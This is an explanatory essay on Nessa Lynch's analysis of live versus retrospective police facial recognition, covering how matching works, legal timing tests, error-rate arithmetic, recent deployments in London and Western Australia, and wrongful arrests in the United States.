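# Nessa Lynch on live and retrospective facial recognition, and how the law should treat each

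## What is the difference between live and retrospective facial recognition?

Facial recognition technology is software that compares a face in one image with faces in others and estimates whether they belong to the same person. Police use it in two main ways. In live facial recognition, the software compares faces in a running camera feed with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police want to find, and immediately alerts them to a possible match. In retrospective facial recognition, police run the comparison later, on footage or images already recorded. The software can be identical, but the timing affects whose faces it handles and what police can do with a result. Nessa Lynch, a scholar of criminal law and biometrics (the measurement of bodily traits to identify people), has argued in two co-written reports that live use is more dangerous.

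Lynch studied law at University College Cork, did her PhD at the University of Otago and taught at Victoria University of Wellington from 2008 to 2022. She then spent two years in a senior leadership role at New Zealand Police. According to University College Cork's staff profile, *Nessa Lynch*, she is now its Matheson Professor in Law, Innovation and Technology, and she chairs the New Zealand Police expert panel on emergent technologies.

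New Zealand's Law Foundation funded the earlier report, *Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand*. In it, Lynch, Campbell and colleagues (2020) examined how state bodies and companies used the technology and how the law should regulate it. Lynch's co-authors were Liz Campbell of Monash University, Joe Purshouse of the University of East Anglia and Marcin Betkier, a Wellington privacy lawyer with a degree in computer science. They drew on the literature, legal analysis, public sources and consultation, and in October 2019 they held a workshop in Wellington with people from Police, the Law Commission, the private sector and elsewhere.

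New Zealand Police commissioned the second report. Early in 2020, a small group inside Police had briefly tried Clearview AI, a search tool built on photographs scraped from websites. Official information requests exposed the trial, and Police set up a programme of work on new technology. According to the New Zealand Police web page *Facial recognition technology*, this programme included giving Lynch and Andrew Chen, a computer vision researcher at the University of Auckland, six months to examine current and possible uses of facial recognition. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) describes their access to relevant staff, documents and business units as "unfettered". They interviewed twelve parts of the organisation, from forensics to the privacy team, and asked everyone a standard set of questions about which systems they used, who approved them and how accurate a system had to be before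 they trusted it. They also met Auror and Safer Cities, two firms that connect Police to other people's cameras.

That access makes their account of Police practice better supported than an outsider's could have been, though much of it still relies on what staff told them, and interviewees checked a draft for accuracy. Both authors later took jobs with Police, but neither had done so in 2021, when they made their recommendations. The first was that Police keep live use on hold, which was easy to follow because the review had found no plans for live use. Police accepted all ten recommendations, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Expert review puts spotlight on police use of facial recognition technology*.

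### How the software matches a face

The process starts with an image from a camera or an archive. The software first finds any faces in the image, a step called face detection, which does not identify anyone. It then normalises each face by scaling, rotating and aligning it, so that pictures taken at different distances and angles can be compared. An algorithm extracts a set of features from the normalised face, and these together make up a template, a mathematical description of that face. Lynch and Chen explain that some features are measurements, such as the distance between the eyes, but most are too complex to put into words.

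The algorithm then compares this template with one or more stored templates and gives each pair a similarity score. The system reports a match only if the score meets or exceeds a threshold the operator set beforehand. The score measures resemblance, not the probability that the two faces belong to the same person.

Where to put *t* is a choice with a cost on either side. Two pictures of the same woman can score badly if she has aged, put on a hat or walked under a camera that points down at her, while two strangers can score well. The two ranges overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. With a low *t* the system finds more of the people on the list and produces more false matches, in which it links a face to the wrong person. A high *t* cuts the false matches and lets more wanted people walk by. (Lynch and Chen write of "sensitivity", which runs the other way: high sensitivity means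 a low threshold.)

The number of comparisons also affects how many false matches a system produces. In verification, the software makes a single comparison to check that someone is who they claim to be. Face ID does this to unlock a phone, as does SmartGate, the automated passport gate at New Zealand's border. One-to-many identification compares one face with many stored faces to find out who it is, and a camera over a crowd does this for every face in view. In a hypothetical case where 10,000 people pass a camera linked to a watchlist of 4,000 images, the system makes 40 million comparisons. A threshold that wrongly matches only one pair in ten million would almost never unlock a phone for a stranger, but it would produce about four false matches in the crowd.

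A system can work in real time without being "live" in the sense that worries Lynch. When a phone unlocks by facial recognition, its owner has chosen to hold it up, and the software only checks whether the face matches the owner's.

Comparison is only one of the ten operations that Lynch and colleagues list, from collecting the image to deleting it. They suggest that the critical legal issues may concern other steps, for instance where the images came from and whether anybody keeps or reuses the templates.

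### One passer-by, two uses

Suppose a woman walks down a shopping street where police are using a live facial recognition camera. The camera films her along with everybody else, and within moments the software makes a template of her face and compares it with every image on the watchlist. If no score reaches the threshold, she walks on, quite possibly without ever learning that she was checked. If a score does reach it, the system sends an alert. Lynch (2020), in *Facial recognition technology is here. New Zealand's law is nowhere near ready*, described how a camera operator using South Wales Police's equipment in Cardiff could review the match before deciding whether anyone should intervene.

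With live facial recognition, police can approach someone very soon after a camera scans them. During a 2026 trial in Western Australia, the police commissioner was giving a press conference near a marked van whose cameras were checking the crowd against a watchlist of around 4,000 people. Halfway through, the system flagged a wanted woman and officers approached her, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. The New Zealand Police Association's *Live facial recognition* confirmed the same year that New Zealand Police do not use the technology.

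Suppose instead that there is no live camera, and a man with a gun robs a shop on that street. An investigator collects the CCTV footage, which includes our passer-by because she walked past the door. What happens to her face depends on which of two quite different things the investigator is trying to find out.

Police may already have a suspect and want to know where he appears in recorded footage. The High Tech Crime Group, a specialist unit within New Zealand Police, can use BriefCam for this. The program makes footage searchable by things like a red cap, a number plate or a face. Lynch and Chen stress that it is a tool for finding a known person in footage. It can cut hundreds of hours of video down to a few clips, which an officer then watches. To do that, the software has to compare the woman's face with the suspect's, but it compares her with one man rather than the thousands of people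 the street camera compared her with, and only because she happened to be near a robbery.

If nobody knows who the robber is, the investigator takes a still of his face, called the probe image, and has it run against a reference database, a stored collection of identified faces. The software compares the robber with the people in the database, most of whom were nowhere near the shop. It does not use the woman's face from the footage. When Lynch and Chen wrote, Police were preparing a system that might hold about 1.85 million offender images from 800,000 people, and some 245,000 records of firearms licence holders. Staff would search the firearms records only if the incident involved a firearm. If the woman owns a hunting rifle, such a search could include her licence photograph.

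New Zealand Police now carry out retrospective searches. In *Our place in the face race*, an article for the Police Association, Amos describes a team of four that compares images of unknown suspects with images police lawfully hold, meaning those they obtained and kept under a legal power, a warrant or consent. These include prisoner and firearms licence photographs but not passport or driver licence photographs. The software produces a list of candidates. A trained examiner compares the faces feature by feature, a second examiner reviews the work, and a supervisor approves the result, which goes to investigators as a lead, not as evidence. The process usually takes a day or two. The team ran 98 searches in roughly its first three months.

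Lynch and Chen describe a planned rule that would cap the list of results, for example at the top twenty. Such a list contains the closest faces in the database. If the robber isn't in the database, all twenty will be the wrong people unless the threshold screens them out.

The software doesn't require police to keep the two tasks separate. Lynch and Chen foresaw that police might compare the faces in footage with a large reference database instead of a short list drawn up for one investigation. Such a search could identify our passer-by simply because she had walked down the street. This would be similar to what the live camera did to her, except that it would happen later.

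### Where the line falls in time

Most searches are easy to label as live or retrospective. An alert that arrives while the person is still in view is live, and a search run a week after a robbery is retrospective. Searches with a short delay are harder to label, because an operator could delay every image in a live system by ninety seconds and call the result retrospective.

Lynch and Chen put near-real-time matching, "within seconds or minutes" of capture, in the same category as live use because police can still act immediately to catch the person. They call this perhaps "an obvious point" and discuss it in one sentence.

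New Zealand Police word the distinction differently in the August 2024 version of their Police Manual chapter *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*. Use is retrospective when there is "a significant delay" between capturing the image and processing it, "as defined under the EU AI Act", the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Without that delay, the system counts as live. Police published a newer version of the chapter in October 2025.

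The AI Act separates live from retrospective systems by whether there is a significant delay, but it does not say how many minutes or hours that is. Under *Article 3* of the Act, on the European Commission's website, capture, comparison and identification in a real-time system all happen "without a significant delay". The term "real-time" also covers "limited short delays", so that nobody can use them to get round the rules. Any other remote identification system is a "post" system. *Recital 17*, on the same site, extends real-time use to "near-live" footage.

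The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, state that whether a delay is significant depends on the case, but that it is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera captured them. Screening visitors as they enter a concert is real-time use, while running facial recognition on the same footage after the concert to identify someone who caused an incident there is retrospective.

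If police run a search an hour after capture, the Commission's marker may classify it differently depending on the place. The woman is long gone from the shopping street, so the search there is retrospective, but she may well still be in her seat at a cricket match, where the same search starts to look live. Lynch and Chen's test does not settle the matter either. An hour is longer than most people mean by "minutes", but their reason for the rule applies fully at the cricket match, because officers could still walk over to her.

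Very short delays create the opposite problem. A pedestrian can be out of a camera's view in thirty seconds. If "the place" means that stretch of pavement, a search five minutes later would be retrospective, even though an officer around the corner could still stop her. That would fit poorly with the Act's wording on short delays, so the Commission presumably has a larger area in mind, but it does not say how large. Lynch and Chen's version works better here because five minutes clearly counts as "minutes" and police can still act.

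The Police test measures the time from capture to processing by the software. Suppose the software produces a candidate list within a minute, but the examiners do not finish reviewing it until the next day. Read literally, the Police wording makes this live use. On Lynch and Chen's reasoning it should not be, because nobody could have acted on the match in time. The AI Act arguably supports their view, because it requires both the comparison and the identification to be prompt for use to count as live.

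A test based on time can also count a search as live when it involves no crowd and no watchlist. According to the European Commission, if an officer secretly photographs someone with a phone and sends the picture to a database for an immediate search, that may, depending on the circumstances, fall under the AI Act's restrictions on real-time police use. The officer is trying to name an unknown person, a task that seemed clearly retrospective after the robbery, but here the person is still present. Lynch and Chen noted that remote identification might help officers at the roadside, where many of their encounters with the public take place. Under Lynch and Chen's rule on timing, a roadside search that returned a name within a minute would count as live use.

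## Why does Lynch say live use needs a stronger justification?

Lynch and Chen call live facial recognition the riskiest way police can use the technology. Their reasons are worth separating because better software would remove only some of them.

The most basic reason is that a live camera processes the face of everyone in view, whether or not police have any interest in them. It would do so even if the algorithm never made a mistake. Police footage of a robbery also shows bystanders, but police collected it because of one incident, and Lynch and Chen treat that as a real constraint.

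Lynch and Chen also argue that live use gives police a new power, while most retrospective use only speeds up old work. Officers have always been able to search hours of CCTV footage for a suspect. Software does this faster, and a person can repeat the search to check the result. In theory, officers could also watch every camera in a city and record where everybody went, but no force has enough staff. Software that did this would produce information that nobody had before, and Lynch and Chen think this shifts power from individuals to police.

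This distinction is less sharp than it sounds. An officer checking faces at a stadium gate against a few photographs does the same job as live facial recognition, only more slowly, and New Zealand Police already watch some camera feeds live during parades and big matches. Lynch and Chen accept that the new capabilities could be described as just an increase in speed and scale. But no officer could compare as many passers-by with a long list of photographs as the cameras can. Lawyers challenging London's Metropolitan Police in court said the force's cameras checked over 50,000 faces at Oxford Circus in under five hours one day in December 2025, according to CoinGeek's *Australian police trial live facial recognition*.

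Officers also have to act quickly on live alerts. An alert is most useful while the person is nearby, so an officer may have only moments to decide whether to stop someone. New Zealand's retrospective searches usually leave a day or two for review. Lynch and Chen conclude that live errors are likely to do more harm because there is less time to catch them.

Lynch and Chen expect Māori to bear more of that harm. Māori were about 16% of the population when they wrote, but 38% of the people police took action against and 51% of prisoners. They could not find an ethnic breakdown of the images police hold, but inferred from the national DNA database that Māori would be over-represented in those images too, and therefore on any watchlist police drew from them.

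They also expected the software to be less accurate on Māori faces, but they had less evidence for this and found no studies. The closest evidence was a government test of an online identity service, which more often failed to recognise users with medium skin tones. On a street camera, that kind of failure would mean missing a wanted person rather than stopping an innocent one. They also heard that sisters may all wear the same *moko kauae*, a traditional chin tattoo, which could lead the software to confuse the sisters.

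The make-up of the watchlist seems to me the stronger reason, because it applies even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone. False matches tend to happen between people who look alike, so if a list contains many Māori faces, a Māori passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it.

### How a small error rate can produce mostly wrong alerts

Police usually report errors as a share of all the faces scanned, which makes the error rate look tiny. For someone an officer has just stopped, the more relevant number is the share of alerts that are correct, which depends heavily on how many wanted people were in the crowd.

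Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people, 10 of whom are on the watchlist. The system detects 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 100 people. An officer who acted on all of the roughly 108 alerts would approach the right person only 8 times, or about 7% of the time.

If the false match rate drops tenfold to 0.01%, there are about 10 wrong alerts and the same 8 right ones, so still fewer than half of the alerts (about 44%) are right.

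(These rates are per person scanned, across the whole watchlist. The one-in-ten-million rate used earlier for a camera over a crowd was per pair of faces. With 4,000 images on the list, it works out at about 0.04% per person.)

Police can also increase the share of alerts that are correct without changing the software, by putting the camera where more wanted people go. If the crowd included 100 listed people instead of 10, and the system still detected 80% of them, about 89% of alerts would be correct at the 0.01% rate.

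### What happened in recent deployments

Police forces now report error rates far below both rates in the example. Western Australia's 2026 trial lasted five months, with 100 deployments at 43 locations. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the system scanned 1,380,882 faces and generated 292 alerts, of which 9 were incorrect. Police made 122 arrests, identified and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders, and located 10 people to check on their welfare.

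The force gives its error rate as 0.00065%, dividing the nine incorrect alerts by all the faces. Civil Liberties Australia disputes this calculation, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives a much higher error rate, about 3%, but about 97% of alerts were still correct, far above 44%.

London's figures are similar. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports more than three million faces scanned, 10 false alerts and 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. Its later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gives 12 false alerts for the calendar year 2025.

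In one of two smaller London trials, the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to lampposts and other structures in Croydon for six months and used them in 24 operations, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* gives the number of faces scanned and reports a single false alert. In the other trial, which cost £320,000, British Transport Police used live facial recognition at railway stations, according to Liang (2026) in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

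| Deployment | Faces scanned | Wrong alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 122 |
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| London railway stations, reported September 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | none directly |

Croydon and the London stations had nearly the same error rate per face but very different results. The Metropolitan Police chose Croydon partly because crime there was high. At the stations, the system had scanned over 330,000 people by June 2026 and produced one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against the technology. A low error rate therefore doesn't establish that a deployment justified scanning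 hundreds of thousands of people.

These trials also give some evidence on Lynch and Chen's worry about rushed decisions. In London, the system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. In Western Australia, the police commissioner said that officers interacted with the person after all nine incorrect alerts, but that none of these led to an arrest or a complaint. Officers there were supposed to assess each alert before approaching anyone, and apparently that check caught none of the nine errors. This supports the claim that quick checks are weak. By the forces' own accounts, though, the harm seems to have been fairly small, whereas errors in retrospective searches have led to wrongful arrests in the United States.

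The errors may not fall evenly across racial groups. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of London's ten false alerts involved Black people. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in eighteen, and if 40% were, about one time in eighty. The makeup of the watchlist matters too, for the reason given above about Māori. Ten cases are too few to show whether the algorithm is biased or the watchlist is lopsided, but the person stopped in the street has the same experience either way.

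All of these figures come from the forces themselves, and the arrest totals have no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how many of the 962 people officers would have found anyway, or what else they could have done with the time. For Croydon, the Metropolitan Police do compare crime in the area with the same period a year earlier, and report a fall of 10.5%. But London's murder rate was also at a record low. The force credits facial recognition for that too, though it could equally be a sign that some crime was falling for other reasons. A similar district without cameras would have made a better comparison.

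In 2021 Lynch and Chen complained that there was very little evidence on whether live use works or is worth its cost. They wanted police to ask how accurate it is and how it compares with the alternatives. Five years later the accuracy figures are much better, but the comparison with alternatives is still mostly missing. Western Australia Police have begun an internal evaluation of their trial.

### Would people stay away from a protest?

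Lynch and Chen argue that live monitoring of protests or community events could have a chilling effect, where people avoid lawful conduct because they expect to be watched. They extend this argument to children, who make up about a fifth of New Zealand's population and had recently taken part in the School Strike for Climate.

The argument is based on rights, not on measurements of whether people are deterred. People have rights to free expression and peaceful assembly, but some will not want police to know they attended an event, and a camera that can identify them gives them a reason to stay at home. The review does include some evidence about attitudes. In a 2020 survey by New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, 41% of respondents were concerned about CCTV and facial recognition. British football fans wore face coverings or held up signs when police scanned them at matches. This evidence does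 not show that people stay away, because concern may not change their behaviour and the fans still attended.

To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare something like attendance at similar events with and without cameras. This would be difficult because police tend to choose events for reasons that also affect attendance.

Some of the support for a chilling effect comes from police. In 6PR's *Police hail deterrence as real success of AI facial recognition trial* (2026), the Western Australian commissioner said that arrests were only part of the trial's success and pointed to visible deterrence. If a marked van can deter someone who means to steal, it can presumably also deter someone who wants to protest without police knowing about it. The commissioner's claim is no better measured than Lynch and Chen's, so it would be strange to accept one and dismiss the other.

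I don't think Lynch and Chen's argument depends on the effect being large. Someone who stays away from a protest leaves no record of that choice, so police would have no complaint to investigate or error to count.

### The police case for live use

The strongest example came from New Zealand Police staff, who told Lynch and Chen that live facial recognition could help find a terrorism suspect or an armed suspect at large. Retrospective matching can establish who the suspect is and where he was an hour ago, but officers need to know where he is now. The same is true of someone who has threatened to attack a particular building, which a camera could monitor without an officer standing there all day.

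This use also avoids some of the problems above. The watchlist might contain only one person, so the software would compare each passer-by with one face instead of thousands, which leaves far fewer chances of a false match. Police can switch the system off once they have caught him. But a wrong alert could send armed officers towards an innocent man, and the camera still scans everyone.

Under Lynch and Chen's own risk chart, a live search for an armed man might count as medium risk. The chart puts "isolated" live use, at a particular place and time and with immediate deletion of data, in that group. But it also lists real-time decisions and the use of footage from public places as high risk, so it isn't clear which group the search would belong to.

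Live facial recognition only finds people who are already on a watchlist. Several interviewees mentioned the Christchurch mosque attacks as a reason to use facial recognition. Live use could help police pursue a known attacker, but it would not have picked out someone they had no reason to look for.

The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, makes a broader case. He argues that policing will fail unless it uses technology to keep pace with criminals, as quoted in AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). More than a quarter of the 962 arrests concerned violence against women and girls. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, an alert led officers to a man wanted by the courts since 2015 for harassing a woman. That case partly answers the question about alternatives, since ordinary policing had evidently failed to find him for almost ten years.

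Most live use, however, is more routine than a search for a gunman. Half the alerts in Western Australia were for registered sex offenders, whom officers then spoke to but who were not necessarily wanted for arrest. Biometric Update reported that the woman flagged during the commissioner's press conference was wanted for failing to appear in court.

Lynch and Chen would limit any future live use to high-impact cases, but they admit that this is hard to write into a rule. Someone preparing a terrorist attack may so far have committed only firearms offences, which can rank as less serious, so a simple list of serious offences could exclude the very case that people use to justify the technology.

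### A pause, with seven conditions

In 2020, Lynch and colleagues called for a moratorium on live facial recognition by police. They thought the benefits of facial recognition surveillance were becoming easier to see, while its effect on civil liberties was subtler "but certainly pernicious". A moratorium is temporary, so their proposal left open the possibility of live use later.

The 2021 review set out what would have to happen first. Lynch and Chen wanted the pause they recommended to last for a minimum period, and they wanted police to announce it publicly, as Police Scotland had done. Police should not go further until they had met at least these seven conditions:

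- They have a clear purpose, and live use is strictly necessary for it.
- They have consulted the community, especially the people most likely to feel the effects.
- They have considered less intrusive alternatives.
- They have considered and mitigated the impact on Māori, children and young people.
- They can assure accuracy, particularly with regard to bias and discrimination.
- They can assure oversight and governance.
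- They have developed ways for victims of misuse or errors to appeal and get redress.

Lynch and Chen warned that police might never meet all seven at once, in which case they should consider ruling out live use permanently.

The newer deployment figures bear mainly on accuracy, and results from London and Perth can't establish how well a system would work on Māori faces. A police force can also do well on accuracy but badly on other things, such as consultation. Burt (2026) reports in *Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA* that the privacy watchdog and Aboriginal advocates in Western Australia called the consultation on the police trial rushed and inadequate.

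A pause would achieve little if police could use other people's facial recognition systems. When Lynch and Chen wrote, New Zealand Police owned no CCTV cameras for public spaces and relied on feeds from councils, businesses and religious groups. Police could not run facial recognition on those feeds, but some private owners had live systems of their own. Lynch and Chen expected that owners would increasingly offer police their matches or invite police to supply a watchlist. This problem has become more pressing since Foodstuffs North Island trialled live facial recognition in its supermarkets. The Privacy Commissioner assessed that trial in 2025.

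Lynch and Chen advised applying the same rules whoever owns the system. If police have paused live use on their own cameras, they should also pause it on other people's and refuse offers from private companies. Lynch and Chen acknowledged the counterargument that shops already hand over CCTV footage and police already ask people to watch for a suspect. They replied that automated matching allows continuous monitoring that would otherwise need a dedicated member of staff, and that the consequences for the person flagged are the same whoever owns the camera.

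The rule is easy to apply when a company offers police a live feed of matches, but harder when a supermarket's system flags a man with a history of violence and a frightened employee calls the police. Officers can hardly refuse to come, even though a live match prompted the call.

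## Is retrospective matching safe enough for lighter rules?

Lynch and Chen think retrospective matching can be safe enough for lighter rules, as long as police keep to certain limits. A retrospective search involves no live tracking, and it leaves time for a trained person to check the result before anyone acts on it.

They also argue that the software can protect people's privacy. An officer who watches two hundred hours of CCTV to find one man also sees everyone else who walked past, and may notice things that have nothing to do with the case. A program that cuts the footage down to a few clips spares those people the officer's attention. But the program still has to process their faces, so they gain little privacy if police keep the templates and search them again for someone else.

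Lynch and Chen rate retrospective analysis of footage as "medium-low" risk in one chapter and "medium" in another. They rate a search of formal police photographs, such as those taken in custody, as low risk if the safeguards are good enough.

Rating a database search for an unknown face lower than a search of footage for a known suspect looks odd. A wrong match in the footage mostly wastes the time an officer spends watching a clip of a stranger. It seems worse for a database search to give police the name of somebody who may have had nothing to do with the crime.

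All these ratings come with conditions. Police must have collected the footage lawfully, through a warrant or with consent. The reference database should hold a limited set of formally collected images. Lynch and Chen think the risk rises if police merge databases, add photographs from other agencies or let officers at the roadside run their own searches. More than one person trained in the software's limitations should review its output. Interviewees said investigators would try to corroborate a match with evidence such as fingerprints before making a decision. Lynch and Chen also suggest that police consider allowing facial comparison only for serious crimes.

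Lynch and Chen also wanted audit trails. Police kept logs of who used the community camera networks, but the researchers heard that staff might not check those logs regularly. A log can help someone reconstruct what happened after a complaint, but no one will find misuse through it unless they read it.

### The risk lists cut across the line

Lynch and Chen's risk chart sorts features of a system, rather than whole systems, into four levels.

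| Level | Features |
|---|---|
| Lower | Opt-in consent, with a real alternative and little at stake; one-to-one checks of lawfully obtained images; anonymous counting that keeps only totals |
| Medium | Trained staff who know the system's limits; one agency searching another's images; retrospective analysis of lawfully obtained data, with trained people deciding; private suppliers; "one-to-many identity verification"; anonymous demographic analysis of groups; isolated live use at one place and time, with immediate deletion |
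| High | Grave consequences, such as identification in criminal proceedings; wide deployments, including those that use images gathered online; privately controlled systems without police checks; overseas transfers without proper contracts; low or uncertain accuracy; several technologies combined; effects on Māori and Māori data sovereignty; one-to-many identification; real-time decisions; images from public places; analysis of a crowd's emotions |
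| Unacceptable for now | Tracking people, building detailed profiles of them, discriminating against them or recognising them from a distance; highly automated systems used without consent; use by officers without controls or audit trails; profiling individuals by mood or psychology |

Suppose police take a still of an unknown robber from a street camera and search a database for him. The search is retrospective and trained examiners review it, which are medium-risk features on the chart. But it is also one-to-many identification, uses an image from a public place, and may lead to criminal proceedings, which are all high-risk features. In their chapter on police uses, Lynch and Chen rated this kind of database search low risk. The chart has no rule for combining the levels, so it works better as a checklist of risks than as a way to grade a system.

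Lynch and Chen list one-to-many searching under both medium and high risk. The medium entry refers to "identity verification" and the high entry to identification, although they define verification elsewhere as a one-to-one comparison. They may have meant to separate checking whether someone in custody has given a false name from identifying a stranger in a picture. That distinction would be sensible, because police can also take the fingerprints of someone in custody.

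Lynch and Chen are much clearer about images scraped from websites, calling their use with facial recognition "high risk and very problematic" and advising police to avoid it. People shared those pictures for their own reasons and generally did not agree to let police search them. Lynch and Chen also say that searching footage against a scraped database is much riskier than searching it against a short list of suspects. Both searches are retrospective, so here the choice of database affects the risk more than the delay does.

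### What one database search can return

Suppose police search for the robber in a database of 800,000 people, and the software wrongly matches one person in 100,000. The search returns about eight wrong names. If the robber is in the database and the software finds him, investigators get about nine names, one of them right. If police have never photographed him, they get about eight names, all wrong, and the list may look much the same.

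A live camera produces more wrong alerts as more people walk past, while a database search produces more wrong candidates as the database grows. In this example, adding 245,000 firearms licence records would produce two or three more wrong candidates, and a database of a billion people would produce about 10,000. Capping the list at twenty would hide most of them, but the remaining twenty would be the closest lookalikes among a billion people, so an examiner would find them harder to rule out.

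This is why corroboration matters. Suppose investigators check something unrelated to the face, such as whether each candidate was in the city that day, and the check would clear 99 of every 100 innocent people. Then only about one search in thirteen would leave any of the eight innocent candidates under suspicion. Asking a witness to pick the candidate out of a line-up is a much weaker check, because the software chose that candidate for looking like the robber.

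### Wrongful arrests in the United States

Police in Jacksonville, Florida, had time to check a facial recognition match but apparently did not check it properly. In April 2025, a man there bought a car from someone he had met in a grocery store car park, then learned that it was stolen. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran surveillance footage of the seller through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. According to Lancaster (2026), in *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work at the time of the sale. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges.

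If the 85% was a similarity score, it showed only that Richardson looked a lot like the seller, as one would expect of the top result from a large database.

The same sheriff's office ran grainy images through facial recognition software for police in neighbouring Jacksonville Beach, who were investigating an attempted child abduction. The software flagged Robert Dillon, who lived and worked 300 miles away, and police arrested him in August 2024. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Jacksonville Beach over the arrest in June 2026. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports the arrest of another innocent man in Jacksonville, whom she calls Nick. The arrest cost him $45,000, and a police report on him remained on file even though a judge had ordered its removal.

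McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, says the mistake is treating candidates as probable cause, the American legal standard for an arrest, instead of as leads that need independent investigation. New Zealand Police have a rule against this, under which examiners pass on a match only as a lead. But the detective who receives the match also has to treat it that way, even when keen to close a case.

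The case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, shows other ways a lead can go wrong. In spring 2025, someone used fake identity documents to commit bank fraud around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on a fake ID through Clearview AI, the tool New Zealand Police briefly tried in 2020, and it led them to Lipps. They passed her name to Fargo police, who obtained a warrant for her arrest. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photographs of the suspect. The chief pointed out that a person who uses a fake ID isn't necessarily the person pictured on it.

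If the fake ID carried a picture of Lipps, the software matched the faces correctly, but the conclusion drawn from the match was still wrong. Then neither a more accurate algorithm nor a second examiner comparing the same two faces would have helped her. A detective could have helped by checking where she was at the time. West Fargo police had the same lead and decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone.

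Tennessee officers arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025, and she left jail in North Dakota on 24 December, after 163 days in custody, or a little over five months. Some reports round this up to six months. Prairie Public (2026) gives 30 October as the date she entered the North Dakota jail, so she spent 108 days in custody in Tennessee and 55 in North Dakota.

It isn't clear that the facial match caused all 163 days of Lipps's detention. Her own complaint states that Tennessee held her while it resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Sottile reported in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that Fargo police told CNN they could not determine whether the delay came from a probation violation or from her fighting extradition. The 55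 days in North Dakota are easier to attribute to the fraud case. The court set bail at $100,000, which she could not pay.

Lipps is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that the detective lacked probable cause, that she looked different from the woman in the surveillance footage, and that the department failed to train its officers. The police chief has admitted some errors, including not sending the surveillance photographs to the state's facial recognition centre. But the city denies her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

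Lancaster reports that the ACLU has identified at least 15 people whom American police have arrested since 2019 because of bad facial recognition results. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count without knowing how many searches police ran. The count also leaves out anyone who never learned that facial recognition had led police to them.

Still, these cases weaken the argument that a delay makes errors less harmful. When a live alert is wrong, the person is standing in front of an officer and can show identification, and London's mistaken stops were brief. After a retrospective search, officers who know only that there is a warrant may arrest the person months later and a thousand miles away. The delay gives police a chance to catch an error, but one they miss can do far more damage than a mistaken live alert.

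American police practice and bail rules differ from New Zealand's, so the cases do not show how often this would happen there. They do suggest that the medium rating for retrospective matching depends mostly on Lynch and Chen's conditions. Without limits on the database and a rule that someone must look for other evidence, it hardly deserves that rating.

### Can police track people through old footage?

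Accurate matches raise a separate objection about surveillance. On 13 February 2024, the Irish parliament's justice committee heard evidence on a bill to let the Garda Síochána, the national police, use facial recognition. Daragh Murray, a law lecturer at Queen Mary University of London, told the committee that both live and retrospective use could "monitor, track and profile large amounts of the population". He wanted a moratorium on the technology, according to The Irish Times' *Academics warn of facial recognition technology’s ‘chilling effects’ and potential social harm*.

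Suppose a city keeps thirty days of footage from all its street cameras, and police run every face in it against a large database and sort the results by name. They would have a month-long record of where each recognised person went and whom they met. In one respect this is more powerful than live matching, which can only identify people already on a watchlist. With stored footage, police can pick someone today and trace what that person did three weeks ago, before anybody suspected them of anything.

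Delay does little to protect protesters either. Someone who fears that police will learn she attended a march has little reason to care whether they learn it immediately or days later. Lynch and Chen mention that American police used facial recognition to find a prominent Black Lives Matter protester in connection with an assault on an officer. The police were investigating a particular offence, but the same method could identify everyone else in the crowd.

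Lynch gave evidence at the same hearing. She said other witnesses had rightly pointed out various risks, but that the committee also had to consider situations in which police could use such technology "in a human rights compliant way" for a legitimate purpose.

Murray and Lynch disagree less than this might suggest, because Murray was describing what the technology makes possible and Lynch what a law might properly allow. Lynch and Chen's chart puts tracking people and building profiles of them in the unacceptable category, with no exception for recorded footage. They disagree about whether limits on retrospective use would hold. If police search only the footage from one robbery for one suspect, they learn little about anyone else. But the same cameras and software could produce the month-long record, so the safety of retrospective matching depends on who enforces the limits.

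The Garda's chief information officer, Andrew O'Sullivan, told the committee that the force did not intend to use real-time recognition and that a person would make every decision. That doesn't answer Murray's point, because a person can decide to track someone through old footage.

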